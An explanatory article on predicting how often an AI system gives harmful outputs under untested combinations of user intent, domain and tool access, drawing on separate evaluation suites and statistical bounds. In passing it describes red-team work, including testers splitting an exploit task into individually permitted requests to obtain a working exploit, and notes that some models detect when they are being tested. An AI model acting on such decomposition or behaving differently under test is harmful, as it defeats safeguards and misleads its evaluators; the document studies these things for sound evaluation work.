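# Predicting how often an AI system fails under untested combinations of conditions from separately run evaluation suites

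## What separate evaluation suites measure and what they leave untested

Developers test AI systems before release to estimate how often they produce harmful outputs, such as working malware or advice on committing a crime. They usually run these tests in separate suites. One suite may vary who is asking and why, another the subject of the request, and another the system's abilities, such as running code. Real requests mix these conditions. Someone with bad intentions can ask about a dangerous subject while the system is able to run code, and often nobody has tested that exact combination.

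Predicting how often a system will fail under an untested combination of conditions from separate results is a statistical inference problem. It requires assumptions about which conditions change each other's effects. One way to write down these assumptions is a dependency graph, a diagram that links the conditions that may do so.

### Suites and grades

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) defines an evaluation as the assessment of an AI system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints. It uses "evaluation suite" to mean a collection of evaluations that informs a particular decision about risk, such as whether to release a model. A suite for harmful outputs typically consists of a set of prompts, a fixed system configuration and a rule for grading the answers, and the result is usually a proportion. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark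 Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only metric, and that 68% tested the model with isolated single prompts.

System cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, show how those tests are divided into separate suites. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic ran one set of plainly harmful requests, another of benign requests on sensitive subjects (to catch needless refusals), and a third set of longer conversations in which a simulated user steers the model toward harm. Anthropic also tested the earlier Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent, running 61 malicious and 61 permitted prompts ten times each, and as a computer-use agent, on 112 harmful tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tables for difficult chats, users under 18, agents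 that act through tools, and image inputs.

Testing usually produces too many outputs for people to read them all, so testers commonly use a second language model, the judge, to decide which ones are harmful. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the judge gets typical instructions to answer "yes" if the response gives harmful, actionable help with the request, and "no" if it refuses, redirects or stays too vague. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) has the judge score refusal and unsafe compliance separately. This makes sense because a model can go along with a request without producing anything useful to a criminal. On unsafe compliance, that judge agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A cruder detector that searched for fixed phrases missed most of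 the unsafe responses.

High agreement in one study does not mean that LLM judges are equally reliable in every domain. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated domains such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A difference between the measured rates in two domains can therefore come partly from the judge. Harmful-output rates also depend on where the grading rule draws the line. Anthropic deliberately grades its single-turn tests conservatively, and it flagged many answers that discouraged illegal drug use but included procedural detail. Its grading rubric for longer conversations differs by risk area, and the company warns readers not to compare those scores across areas.

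### Why testers run the suites separately

Combinations of conditions go untested partly because different groups build the evaluations. At Anthropic, internal policy experts write the persona, aims and tactics of each simulated user, while outside firms attack the safeguards. Anthropic reports that one of these firms, Trajectory Labs, made more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours to try to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known software exploits. Another, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts of its own, and Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on tasks it had created independently. These groups have different skills and work on different prompts, so they have little occasion to design a common experiment.

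The bigger obstacle to testing every combination is the number of runs required. Rare failures take many outputs to measure. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a test of 1,000 outputs will contain no harmful ones more than a third of the time. The number of combinations also grows very fast as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two settings each make 1,024 combinations. Testing each one 610 times, the number of runs in the malicious half of Anthropic's coding-agent test, would take 624,640 runs. Real conditions often have more than two settings. The 16 policy areas and seven languages in Anthropic's single-turn tests make 112 combinations, even without tool use.

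It is also hard to know which conditions to drop. Gekker and colleagues say it is essentially impractical for a suite on finding software vulnerabilities to include every meaningfully different kind. They add that seemingly minor details, such as code style or a few lines of irrelevant information, can change a model's success rate considerably.

Software engineers have long used combinatorial testing to handle this problem. They build a covering array, a small set of tests in which every combination of settings of any two conditions (or three, or more) appears at least once. For ten two-setting conditions, six tests are enough to cover every pair. This approach assumes, as *TestifAI* (2026) states, that most failures come from interactions among only a few conditions. The coverage guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the conditions. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) studies systems that answer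 questions about images. If the image variant and the text variant are treated as the two conditions, pairwise coverage requires every possible pairing. Describing each variant by its family and its level permits a smaller array.

Covering arrays are good for exposing failures but much less useful for estimating how often they happen. A single run of a combination reveals almost nothing about a failure rate of 1%, and the six tests leave 1,018 combinations untested. *TestifAI* similarly criticises earlier uses of the method in deep learning, which aimed at diversity and coverage and did not model how interactions affect behaviour.

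### Factors, cells and a running example

A *factor* is a condition that a tester can vary. A hypothetical assistant might have three factors, each with two levels: user intent (U) is benign or malicious, task domain (D) is general or sensitive, and capability setting (C) is without tools or with tools. Each full combination of levels, or *cell*, has a three-digit label in the order U, D, C, with 0 for the ordinary level and 1 for the other. For example, 101 means malicious intent, general domain and tools available. The *baseline cell* has every factor at its ordinary level (000). The *cell rate* is the share of outputs in a cell that are harmful.

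A *one-factor suite* varies one factor and holds the others at baseline. The developer of this assistant has run three, one per factor, and all three include the baseline cell.

| Cell | User intent | Task domain | Tools | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | benign | general | no | 0.1% |
| 100 | malicious | general | no | 2% |
| 010 | benign | sensitive | no | 0.4% |
| 001 | benign | general | yes | 0.3% |
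| 110 | malicious | sensitive | no | never run |
| 101 | malicious | general | yes | never run |
| 011 | benign | sensitive | yes | never run |
| 111 | malicious | sensitive | yes | never run |

At best, this kind of testing covers four of the eight cells. With ten two-level factors, one-factor suites would cover 11 of 1,024. Four cells (000, 011, 101 and 110) are enough to cover every pair of levels in the three-factor example, but they leave 111 untested.

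Many published results come from *mixed suites* rather than one-factor suites. In a mixed suite, the reported rate for one factor is an average over whatever mix of the other factors the items contain. This average is a *marginal rate*. Suppose the assistant's developer had tested malicious intent with prompts drawn half from the general domain and half from the sensitive one, always without tools. The marginal rate for malicious intent would be the average of the rates in 100 and 110, and it would not show how those two rates differ.

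Anthropic's single-turn test of harmful requests is a mixed suite in this sense, because its headline figure averages over 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time, against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. The overall figures do not show that most of this gap came from one policy area, illegal substances. On the consumer site, where a system prompt applies, Fable 5.1's harmless rate was 99.53%. Its share of harmful responses fell about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%, when the product setting changed, and many suites hold that setting fixed.

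### Independence and interaction

Two events are *independent* when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. Events that are dependent because they share a cause can become independent once the cause is known.

Two colleagues commute by different trains from different towns. It snows on one day in ten. Each is late on half of snowy days and 5% of other days, and nothing but the weather connects their journeys. Overall, each is late on 9.5% of days. If their lateness were independent, both would be late on about 0.9% of days (0.095 × 0.095), but because snow delays both, the true figure is about 2.7%, three times as high. On a day known to be snowy, though, knowing that one is late doesn't help predict whether the other is. Their lateness is *conditionally independent* given the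 weather, which means that among snowy days, and also among days without snow, the chance that both are late is the product of their individual chances.

In symbols, with A and B for the two late arrivals and S for the weather, conditional independence means

P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) × P(B | S),

where the bar reads "given". It does not follow that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

An *interaction* is a difference between the actual rate when two or more factors change together and the rate predicted by a *combination rule*, an assumed formula for calculating the combined rate from single-factor effects. Suppose a car skids on 1 trip in 1,000 in ordinary conditions, on 3 with worn tyres and on 4 on a wet road. If the increases add up, worn tyres on a wet road should give 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 skids per 1,000 trips. If the effects multiply, they should give 1 × 3 × 4 = 12. A driver who records 12 has found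 an interaction under the adding rule but none under the multiplying rule. A claim that two factors "do not interact" is therefore incomplete without a stated rule.

How often two conditions occur together does not show how their combination affects the failure rate. Malicious users may prefer the version of an assistant that has tools, but that would not show whether tools make a malicious request more likely to succeed. Tools might be especially dangerous in malicious hands even if malicious and benign users chose them equally often. Usage data can show who uses tools, but only outputs from malicious requests made with tools can show directly what happens when the two are combined.

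Published system cards give reasons to take interactions between conditions seriously, but don't quite demonstrate them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's performance on the standard harmlessness tests as broadly comparable to that of Claude Opus 5. In the agent tests, which cover coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. Ranking the models by their chat results would not have predicted this. But the agent tests used different prompts as well as tools, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tools. Isolating it would require running the same malicious requests with and without tools, and doing the same for benign requests.

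### Three meanings of "joint failure rate"

People use the phrase "joint failure rate" for at least three quantities, and a good estimate of one can be a poor estimate of another.

The failure rate can mean the rate in a single untested cell. For the assistant, this might be cell 111, where users are malicious, the domain is sensitive and tools are available. The rate is the share of the system's outputs in that cell that are harmful, and it does not depend on how many such users there are. An evaluator deciding whether to give the system tools in a sensitive setting would want this figure.

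The failure rate can also mean the rate over all real use, the *deployment rate*. To calculate it, multiply each cell's failure rate by its *usage share*, the share of real requests that fall in that cell, and add up the results. A cell with a modest failure rate can add more to the total than a cell with a high one if many more requests fall in it. Benchmark scores do not include usage shares. OpenAI built its main set of chat tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates are not representative of average production traffic. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common the relevant requests are, and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in the implied risk.

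When engineers discuss combined failures, they often mean the chance that several components or safeguards fail on the same request. A deployed assistant may have a model trained to refuse harmful requests and a separate classifier that blocks harmful exchanges, so a harmful exchange gets through only if both fail. Developers tend to test these layers separately. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's training, on the model without its production safeguards, and notes that they measure only one layer of its defences. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the classifier's overall miss rate gives the joint rate only if the two failures are independent. They may not be, because an unusual phrasing that gets past the model may well get past the classifier too. The correct calculation uses the classifier's miss rate on the requests that got past the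 model.

Components can also fail together even when each behaves as its designers intended. Anthropic describes ten sessions in which Trajectory Labs split an exploit task into defensive or educational requests to Fable 5.1, each of which Anthropic's policy allows. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. A suite that grades each of Fable 5.1's answers separately could mark all of them harmless.

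The hypothetical assistant's deployment rate depends on its cell rates, so those are the immediate problem. The developer knows that 0.1% of outputs are harmful at baseline, 2% with malicious intent alone, 0.4% in the sensitive domain alone and 0.3% with tools alone. What do these four rates imply about the rates in cells 110, 101, 011 and especially 111, where all three conditions are present, and what would the developer have to assume to estimate any of them?

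## Defining the rate wanted and making the suites comparable

Before using the four measured rates to make a prediction, the developer has to decide which rate to predict and check that the three suites measured the same thing. When deciding whether to release the assistant, the developer usually needs the deployment rate, which depends on how people use the assistant as well as on how it behaves.

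### Two kinds of independence in one formula

With w for usage share and h for cell rate, the deployment rate R is

R = w(000) × h(000) + w(100) × h(100) + … + w(111) × h(111),

with one term for each of the eight cells. The usage shares add up to 1. The cell rates need not add up to anything, because each is a proportion of a different set of outputs.

The three factors can be "independent" in two senses, one for each half of this formula, and either can hold without the other. They are independent in usage if knowing a request's intent does not help predict its domain or whether it uses tools, so each usage share is a product of overall percentages. They are independent in effect if, under some combination rule, each factor changes the cell rate in the same way whatever the levels of the other factors.

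Suppose 1% of the assistant's requests are malicious, 5% are in the sensitive domain and 20% use tools. If these conditions occur independently among users, cell 111 gets 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0001 of traffic, or 100 requests per million.

But malicious users have reasons to ask about sensitive subjects and to want tools. If half of malicious requests are in the sensitive domain and 60% of those use tools, the share is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.003, or 0.3%. That is 3,000 requests per million, thirty times as many, and the overall percentages of malicious, sensitive and tool-using requests can stay the same. Those three percentages are compatible with any share for cell 111 from zero to 1%, the upper limit being the case where every malicious request is sensitive and uses tools.

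Cell 111 adds thirty times as much to the deployment rate under clustered usage as under independence, whatever its cell rate. If a tenth of its outputs were harmful, it would produce 10 harmful outputs per million requests across the deployment under independence and 300 under clustered usage. The baseline cell, which has about 75% of traffic under independence and a rate of 0.1%, produces about 750 per million.

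Clustered usage can also look like an interaction when there is none. For example, another assistant might produce harmful outputs for 0.1% of benign requests and 2% of malicious ones, with or without tools. If 1% of the requests without tools are malicious, against 10% of those with tools, the usage logs will show harmful rates of 0.12% without tools and 0.29% with them. A reader of those logs could easily conclude that tools more than double the risk. In the reverse case, the usage shares multiply, but tools are far more dangerous when the request is malicious. A developer could therefore know every usage share and still be badly wrong about the cell rates.

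The cell rates also need a careful definition. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes explicit statistical models for benchmark results. NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider population of similar questions. The deployment formula needs generalized accuracy because real users will not send the suite's own prompts. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because the suite's prompts are only a sample of that population. Running the same 200 prompts a hundred times each gives a precise rate for those prompts, but it does not show how much the rate would differ on another 200.

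### Operational profiles

Software reliability engineers call a set of usage shares an *operational profile*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution over the inputs a system receives in actual operation. The same software can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another simply because the two groups ask it to do different things.

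Their method, HIP-LLM, applies this idea to language models. The assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Each subdomain has a count of successes out of a number of trials, from which the method estimates a success probability, θ. It then takes two weighted averages:

domain success rate = sum over subdomains of Ω × θ

system success rate = sum over domains of W × domain success rate

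Here Ω is a subdomain's share of use within its domain, and W is a domain's share of all use. The failure rate is one minus the system success rate, so if harmful outputs count as failures, this is the deployment-rate formula in two steps.

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the assessor believes beforehand, and updates it with the data. HIP-LLM is "imprecise" because it uses a range of priors and reports the range of answers they lead to. The choice of prior matters little when there is plenty of data but can matter a lot when there isn't, and the range of answers makes that visible.

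Changing only the weights can change the result substantially. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested several now-old models on two reading-comprehension benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one and 55.2% on the other, so raising the weight of the harder benchmark from 10% to 90% lowers its combined success rate from about 87% to about 59%. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate only from about 89% to about 85%, because its two scores were closer, at 90% and 84%. A usage profile matters most when rates are uneven, and the hypothetical assistant's rates differ by a factor of twenty across the four measured cells alone.

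In HIP-LLM, Ω is a share *within* a domain, so multiplying W by Ω does not assume that conditions occur independently among users. The calculation that began with 1% malicious requests worked the same way, taking half of those and then 60% of that half. HIP-LLM does assume that the assessor's beliefs about success probabilities in different domains are independent, so learning that a model often fails at law does not change the estimate for coding. The justification is that the two rely on different skills and largely separate training data. Subdomains of one domain share a prior, so results on Python do inform the estimate for C++. Assessors who doubt that two domains are unrelated can group them under a new parent domain.

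This assumption concerns what can be inferred about one rate from another measured rate, not how conditions combine inside the model, and HIP-LLM was not built to predict untested combinations. A developer could treat the eight cells as subdomains, and HIP-LLM would then estimate the four without data from a shared prior informed by the four tested cells. The tested cells average 0.7%, so the estimate for cell 111 could easily come out below the 2% already measured for malicious intent alone. The method does not represent the fact that 111 combines three conditions that each raise the rate.

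Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set their weights in proportion to benchmark size, which gave reasoning 85% of the total, and they state clearly that this is a stand-in and unsuitable for real deployments. A developer with usage logs can estimate better weights for domain and tool use. Intent is harder to estimate because malicious users tend to hide it, and a new tool may have no logs before release. It therefore makes sense to calculate the deployment rate under several plausible profiles, including one in which malicious requests cluster in the sensitive domain.

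HIP-LLM also treats each task as a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. It excludes agentic work, where memory or tool use links one task to the next, so cells with tools may need a different unit of analysis, such as a whole session.

### What has to match before suites can be joined

A usage profile is of little help if the cell rates come from incompatible tests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates, the share of adversarial attempts that succeed, rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on poor measurements. Predicting a combined rate from three suites makes the same kind of comparison, because it treats the difference between two suites' figures as the effect of a factor. The suites need to use the same model version, system prompt, definition of harm, grader and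 number of attempts per item. Each should also include the baseline cell.

Two suites that list the same model name may have tested different versions of the model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that a hosted model's behaviour can change under the same name when the provider reroutes requests, compresses the model or alters the software that runs it. The researchers tried to detect such changes by comparing new answers with stored ones. Using 500 chosen prompts for each of 16 hosted models, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and declined to separate two catalogue entries that appeared to be the same model. A developer could run a similar check by starting every suite with the same fixed set of prompts. Comparing total scores is a weaker check. In the study, 41 pairs of models could not be told apart by ability on a 40-item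 test, yet half of those pairs differed on at least 1,052 individual items.

The system prompt can matter more than the factor under study, as the elevenfold gap between Fable 5.1's two product settings suggests. If a developer ran the intent suite through the bare API and the tool suite in the finished product, the apparent effect of tools would include the effect of the product's system prompt, and tools might seem to make the system safer. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and suites can differ in how obvious this is.

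The definition of harm and the grader need separate checks, because two suites can give the same judge model different instructions, or give the same instructions to judges of different quality. The safest approach is to save every output and have one grader score them all under one rule.

The number of attempts per prompt is easy to overlook. One suite may measure the share of outputs that are harmful, while another measures the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful output in ten attempts. A rate of 2% on the first measure would correspond to about 18% on the second if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, but to only 2% if 2% of prompts failed every time and the rest never did. Converting one figure into the other therefore requires the results of the individual attempts.

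Assuming that attempts are independent can cause large errors. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 one attempt at each of 257 programming tasks, it solved 47.1%. With three attempts at each, it solved 49.4%. Independent attempts would have raised the figure to about 85%, so the model was mostly failing the same tasks each time. Harmful outputs may well cluster on particular prompts in the same way.

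Published guidance is most limited for the kinds of evaluation where the hypothetical developer most needs it. A best-practice document on running evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards and mostly leaves out tests of agents. Suites on malicious intent and tool use are likely to fall into those two categories.

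### Using the baseline cell to find a mismatch

The baseline cell is the only one that all three of the assistant's suites contain, so a mismatch between them can show up there. If each suite runs it 10,000 times and the rate is 0.1%, each should find about 10 harmful outputs. If the intent suite found 10 and the tool suite found 30, chance would be a poor explanation, because with equal true rates, 40 harmful outputs would split at least that unevenly only about once in 450 times. A different grader or system prompt would be a more likely cause. Without the shared cell, the developer would have seen only the tool suite's figure for 001 and attributed the whole excess to tools.

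That calculation treats every output as an independent draw, which is optimistic. Buran and Čadek note in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent sampling predicts, especially for agents. Running the same suite on two different days gives a better idea of how much disagreement is normal.

When harm is rare, two suites of 610 baseline runs can both record no harmful outcomes even if their true rates are 0.1% and 0.3%. More common outcomes can reveal a mismatch between the suites with far fewer runs, so it helps to compare their refusal rates on the same borderline prompts.

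Agreement at baseline can't rule out every mismatch either. A grader may judge everyday requests accurately but miss unsafe financial advice. If the domain suite used that grader, it would match the others in cell 000 but understate the failure rate in cell 010.

A baseline gap also doesn't show how to correct the other figures. Suppose the tool suite had found 0.3% at baseline and 0.9% with tools. If its grader flags three times as many outputs as the other graders in every cell, the developer should divide by three, which gives 0.3% for cell 001. If the grader raises false alarms on an extra 0.2% of all outputs, the developer should subtract 0.2 points, which gives 0.7%. Both explanations fit the raw numbers. If the grader is at fault, regrading the saved outputs would resolve the question, but a wrong system prompt means the suite has to be rerun.

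When neither is possible, a statistical model can absorb part of the mismatch. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing evaluation results that come in groups, such as repeated attempts within questions and questions within domains. For pass-or-fail results it uses a logistic model:

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

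Here p is the probability of the outcome, logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), each X describes a condition of the test and each β is the size of its effect. In the hierarchical version, the effects for related groups come from a common distribution. This pulls each group's estimate toward those of the other groups, more strongly when the group has few results. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

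A developer could use the same structure to give each suite its own offset:

logit(rate in a cell, as measured by a suite) = effect of the cell + offset of the suite

The baseline runs show how far apart the offsets are, and the model removes the estimated difference from the suite's other results. In the example just given, removing the whole gap would lower the tool suite's 0.9% to about 0.3%. Because the model is logistic, it in effect divides the rate instead of subtracting from it, and the developer should be aware of that choice. With only three suites, the estimate of how much offsets typically vary depends heavily on the prior. The model also cannot separate a mismatch that affects only the runs with tools from a real effect of tools, because no other suite has runs with tools.

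Ignoring the grouping is usually worse. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that non-hierarchical methods gave biased estimates, which can make models look different when they are not. Hierarchical models were less biased on question-answering benchmarks and gave the most stable estimates on an agentic benchmark.

Even a well-fitted hierarchical model does not provide usage shares. In one worked example, Luettgau and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A plain average over all items is about 78% because the reasoning set is much larger. HiBayES instead places the overall figure midway between the two domains. This keeps the larger suite from dominating the average, but it amounts to assuming that people use Claude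 equally for coding and reasoning.

### Why correlated scores do not show how conditions combine

Across many models and suites, the models that do badly on one suite may also do badly on another. This correlation alone doesn't show that the two conditions make each other worse.

The item response study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, has the best data for seeing why this doesn't follow. They collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 items in all. Item response theory comes from human testing, where it separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The study uses this version:

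P(safe answer) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability on that benchmark, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then looked for a smaller number of underlying traits that could account for the correlations.

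Three traits, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models, against 47% for a single trait. The study calls these traits factors in the statistical sense, but they are characteristics of models rather than conditions a tester can vary. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering benign requests that look harmful. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

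The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot clearly distinguish between two traits and three. The grouping also matches the type of grader. Language models graded all four benchmarks in the refusal group, simple text matching graded both in the contextual-harm group, and other kinds of trained scoring model graded the two in the truthfulness group. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the graders, which is another reason to use one grader throughout.

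Even if the three traits are entirely real, they describe how models differ from one another, while an interaction concerns how a single model responds when conditions change together. Similarly, a survey might find that people who tolerate alcohol well also tolerate sleeping pills well, but it wouldn't show what happens when one person takes both together.

Two assistants could both have the rates measured here (0.1% at baseline, 2% with malicious intent and 0.3% with tools), yet in cell 101 one might produce harmful outputs 2% of the time and the other 40%. Their scores on the one-factor suites would be identical, so replacing one assistant with the other would leave every correlation between those suites unchanged. Two suites could also be uncorrelated across models even though their conditions interact strongly in every model.

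Correlations across models can still help, but only if someone has already run both the combined cell, 101, and the one-factor suites on several earlier models. Those results might show how the combined rate tends to relate to the separate ones, which could inform a prediction for a similar new model.

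## What the results imply without any independence assumption

The developer of the hypothetical assistant has measured failure rates in four cells and wants the rates in four others. The measured rates alone rule out some values for the other four, without any assumptions about how conditions combine. How much they rule out depends heavily on the kind of suite.

### One-factor suites put no limit on the untested cells

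The 2% rate in cell 100 describes outputs for malicious requests in the general domain without tools. None of the four measured rates includes outputs from cell 111. The rate in that cell could be 0% if, for example, a strict filter switches on whenever a sensitive request comes with tools, or 100% if the model's training against misuse never covered that combination. The suites would produce the same scores in either case, however many runs the developer added.

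A quantity is *identified* if the measured rates and the stated assumptions would determine its exact value given unlimited data. With one-factor suites and no assumptions, the rate in cell 111 is not identified, and any value from 0 to 1 is consistent with the data.

The deployment rate is easier to bound, because a cell that gets few requests can add little to it. Suppose again that 1% of requests are malicious, 5% are sensitive and 20% use tools, independently of one another. The four tested cells then get 98.77% of requests, and their harmful outputs make up 0.16% of all outputs. The untested cells get the remaining 1.23%. If they never produce harm, the deployment rate is 0.16%, and if they always do, it is 1.39%. The width of this range equals the untested cells' share of requests. Most of it comes from cell 011, where benign users make sensitive requests with tools, because that cell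 gets 0.99% of requests and cell 111 gets only 0.01%.

### Two causal models that only a joint intervention can separate

Even richer data, such as usage logs plus experiments that set one factor and let the others vary as they normally do, may not be enough to determine the joint effect. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) shows this with a small example.

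The example has two actions, A₁ and A₂, an outcome Y and a hidden condition C, each of which is on or off. C is on with probability p. A₁ always copies C. A₂ is on only if A₁ and C are both on and a random draw, also with probability p, succeeds. All of this is the same in both models, which differ only in the rule for the outcome:

- In model 1, Y is on if A₁, A₂ and C are all on and another draw with probability p succeeds.
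- In model 2, the rule is the same except that A₁ doesn't matter.

An experimenter can intervene on an action, which means setting it from outside and overriding its usual rule. The two models give these probabilities that Y is on:

| What the experimenter sets | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | p³ | p³ |
| A₁ on | p³ | p³ |
| A₁ off | 0 | 0 |
| A₂ on | p² | p² |
| A₂ off | 0 | 0 |
| A₁ off and A₂ on | 0 | p² |

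The models disagree only when A₁ is off while A₂ and C are on, and only a joint intervention produces that combination. Without intervention, A₁ is off only when C is off. If the experimenter turns A₂ on, A₁ still matches C. If the experimenter turns A₁ off, A₂ turns off too. When p = 0.9, the last row is 0% for one model and 81% for the other, although the two models give the same results in every other experiment.

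### What an additive outcome makes possible

Kekić and colleagues go on to prove that the joint effect is identified if two assumptions hold. The main one is that the outcome is additive:

Y = f₁(A₁, C₁) + f₂(A₂, C₂) + … + U

Each action contributes its own term, f, which can have any shape and can depend on a hidden condition that also influences that action. U is random noise. The other assumption, common support, is that the same combinations of action values can occur in the usage data, in each single-action experiment and under the joint intervention.

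The proof works by cancellation. Take one combination of action values, and compare the average outcome when the experimenter sets one action with the average when all the values arose on their own. Under additivity the contributions of the other actions are the same in both averages, so the difference is a correction for that action alone. Starting from the usage data and adding the correction for every action gives the joint effect:

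joint effect = usage average + sum over actions of (average with that action set − usage average)

Common support is hard for the assistant's developer to meet, because the logs would already have to contain requests in cell 111. The theorem requires them because it allows for hidden conditions that influence both the actions and the outcome. A tester who assigns every factor removes that problem, and additivity alone is then enough to predict the result in cell 111 from one-factor suites. For a yes-or-no outcome such as harm, additivity has to hold for the probabilities. But additivity is only one possible combination rule, and the one-factor results can't show whether it is correct.

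The theorem also extends to groups of actions. If effects add up between groups but may interact within them, joint experiments within each group are enough to identify the joint effect. A developer who suspects that intent and tools interact, but is willing to assume that domain adds its effect separately, would need runs that set intent and tools together and could keep the domain suite as it is.

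The method also requires that a hidden condition influence two actions only if both belong to the same group. In simulations with five actions and 100 randomly generated causal models, the method came close to the accuracy of an estimator trained directly on joint experiments, but it needed more than ten times as much data. All 100 models were additive, so the simulations don't show how often real systems are additive. Kekić and colleagues point to ecology, where additive models have underestimated extinction risks because threats to a species made each other worse.

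### The cap from a mixed suite

A mixed suite gives less detailed results than a one-factor suite, but those results can be more informative about an untested combination because some of the suite's items may belong to it. Suppose the developer had tested malicious intent with a mixed suite of 1,000 malicious items, collected one output for each, and found that 20 outputs were harmful. The marginal rate is 2%. If 50 of the items (5%) are in cell 111, at worst all 20 harmful outputs came from those 50 items, so the rate in cell 111 on this suite's items is at most 20/50, or 40%.

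In general, let m be the marginal rate and s the share of the suite's items that lie in the cell. The marginal rate is an average over cells, so it equals s times the cell's rate plus the contribution of the other cells. That contribution can't be negative, and it can't exceed 1 − s. It follows that

(m + s − 1) / s ≤ cell rate ≤ m / s,

with the lower limit replaced by 0 if it is negative and the upper limit by 100% if it is larger. When harm is rare the lower limit is nearly always 0, so the upper one, the cap, is what matters.

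The cap is useless when s is no larger than m. With a marginal rate of 2%, a cell that holds 2% of the items or fewer could be harmful every time. If 30% of the items were in cell 111, as they would be if the suite matched the clustered usage described earlier, the cap would fall to 6.7%. Suites that rarely include a dangerous combination therefore reveal little about it, even if they are very large.

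Known rates in other cells lower the cap. If half of the malicious items lie in cell 100, where the one-factor suite found a rate of 2%, they account for one of the two percentage points in the marginal rate. That leaves at most one point for cell 111, so the cap drops from 40% to 20%. This calculation requires the two suites to match in the ways already described, since otherwise the 2% may not hold for the mixed suite's items.

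The cap is mainly useful to outsiders who see only a headline rate. A developer who has the individual results can count the failures among the 50 items in cell 111. Fifty outputs give only a rough estimate, but that is much better than "at most 40%". Both the cap and the count apply only to the suite's items, so the failure rate for real requests in cell 111 could be above the cap.

### Several components on the same request

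"Joint failure rate" also commonly means the chance that several components fail on the same request. This rate can be limited more tightly, because all the components handle the same requests and their separate failure rates describe overlapping parts of that set.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks for AI agents. One checks a plan against the user's intent and the rules, another checks that the agent may act in its environment, and the last controls physical execution. For a robot in a care home, the paper assumes the layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time.

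The layers then fail on 5%, 10% and 8% of tasks. If no two ever fail on the same task, at least one fails on 23% of tasks and all three succeed on 77%. If the failures overlap as much as possible, every task on which another layer fails is also one on which the 90% layer fails, and all three succeed on 90%. The truth must lie between these extremes. For n components with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives the *Fréchet bounds*:

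p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ,

where a negative lower limit again becomes 0. Both ends are possible, so the separate rates alone can't support a narrower range. Multiplying the rates, as if the layers were independent, gives 78.7%, close to the bottom.

The lower limit on the probability that all components succeed falls as components are added. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that it is zero for four components that each succeed 75% of the time.

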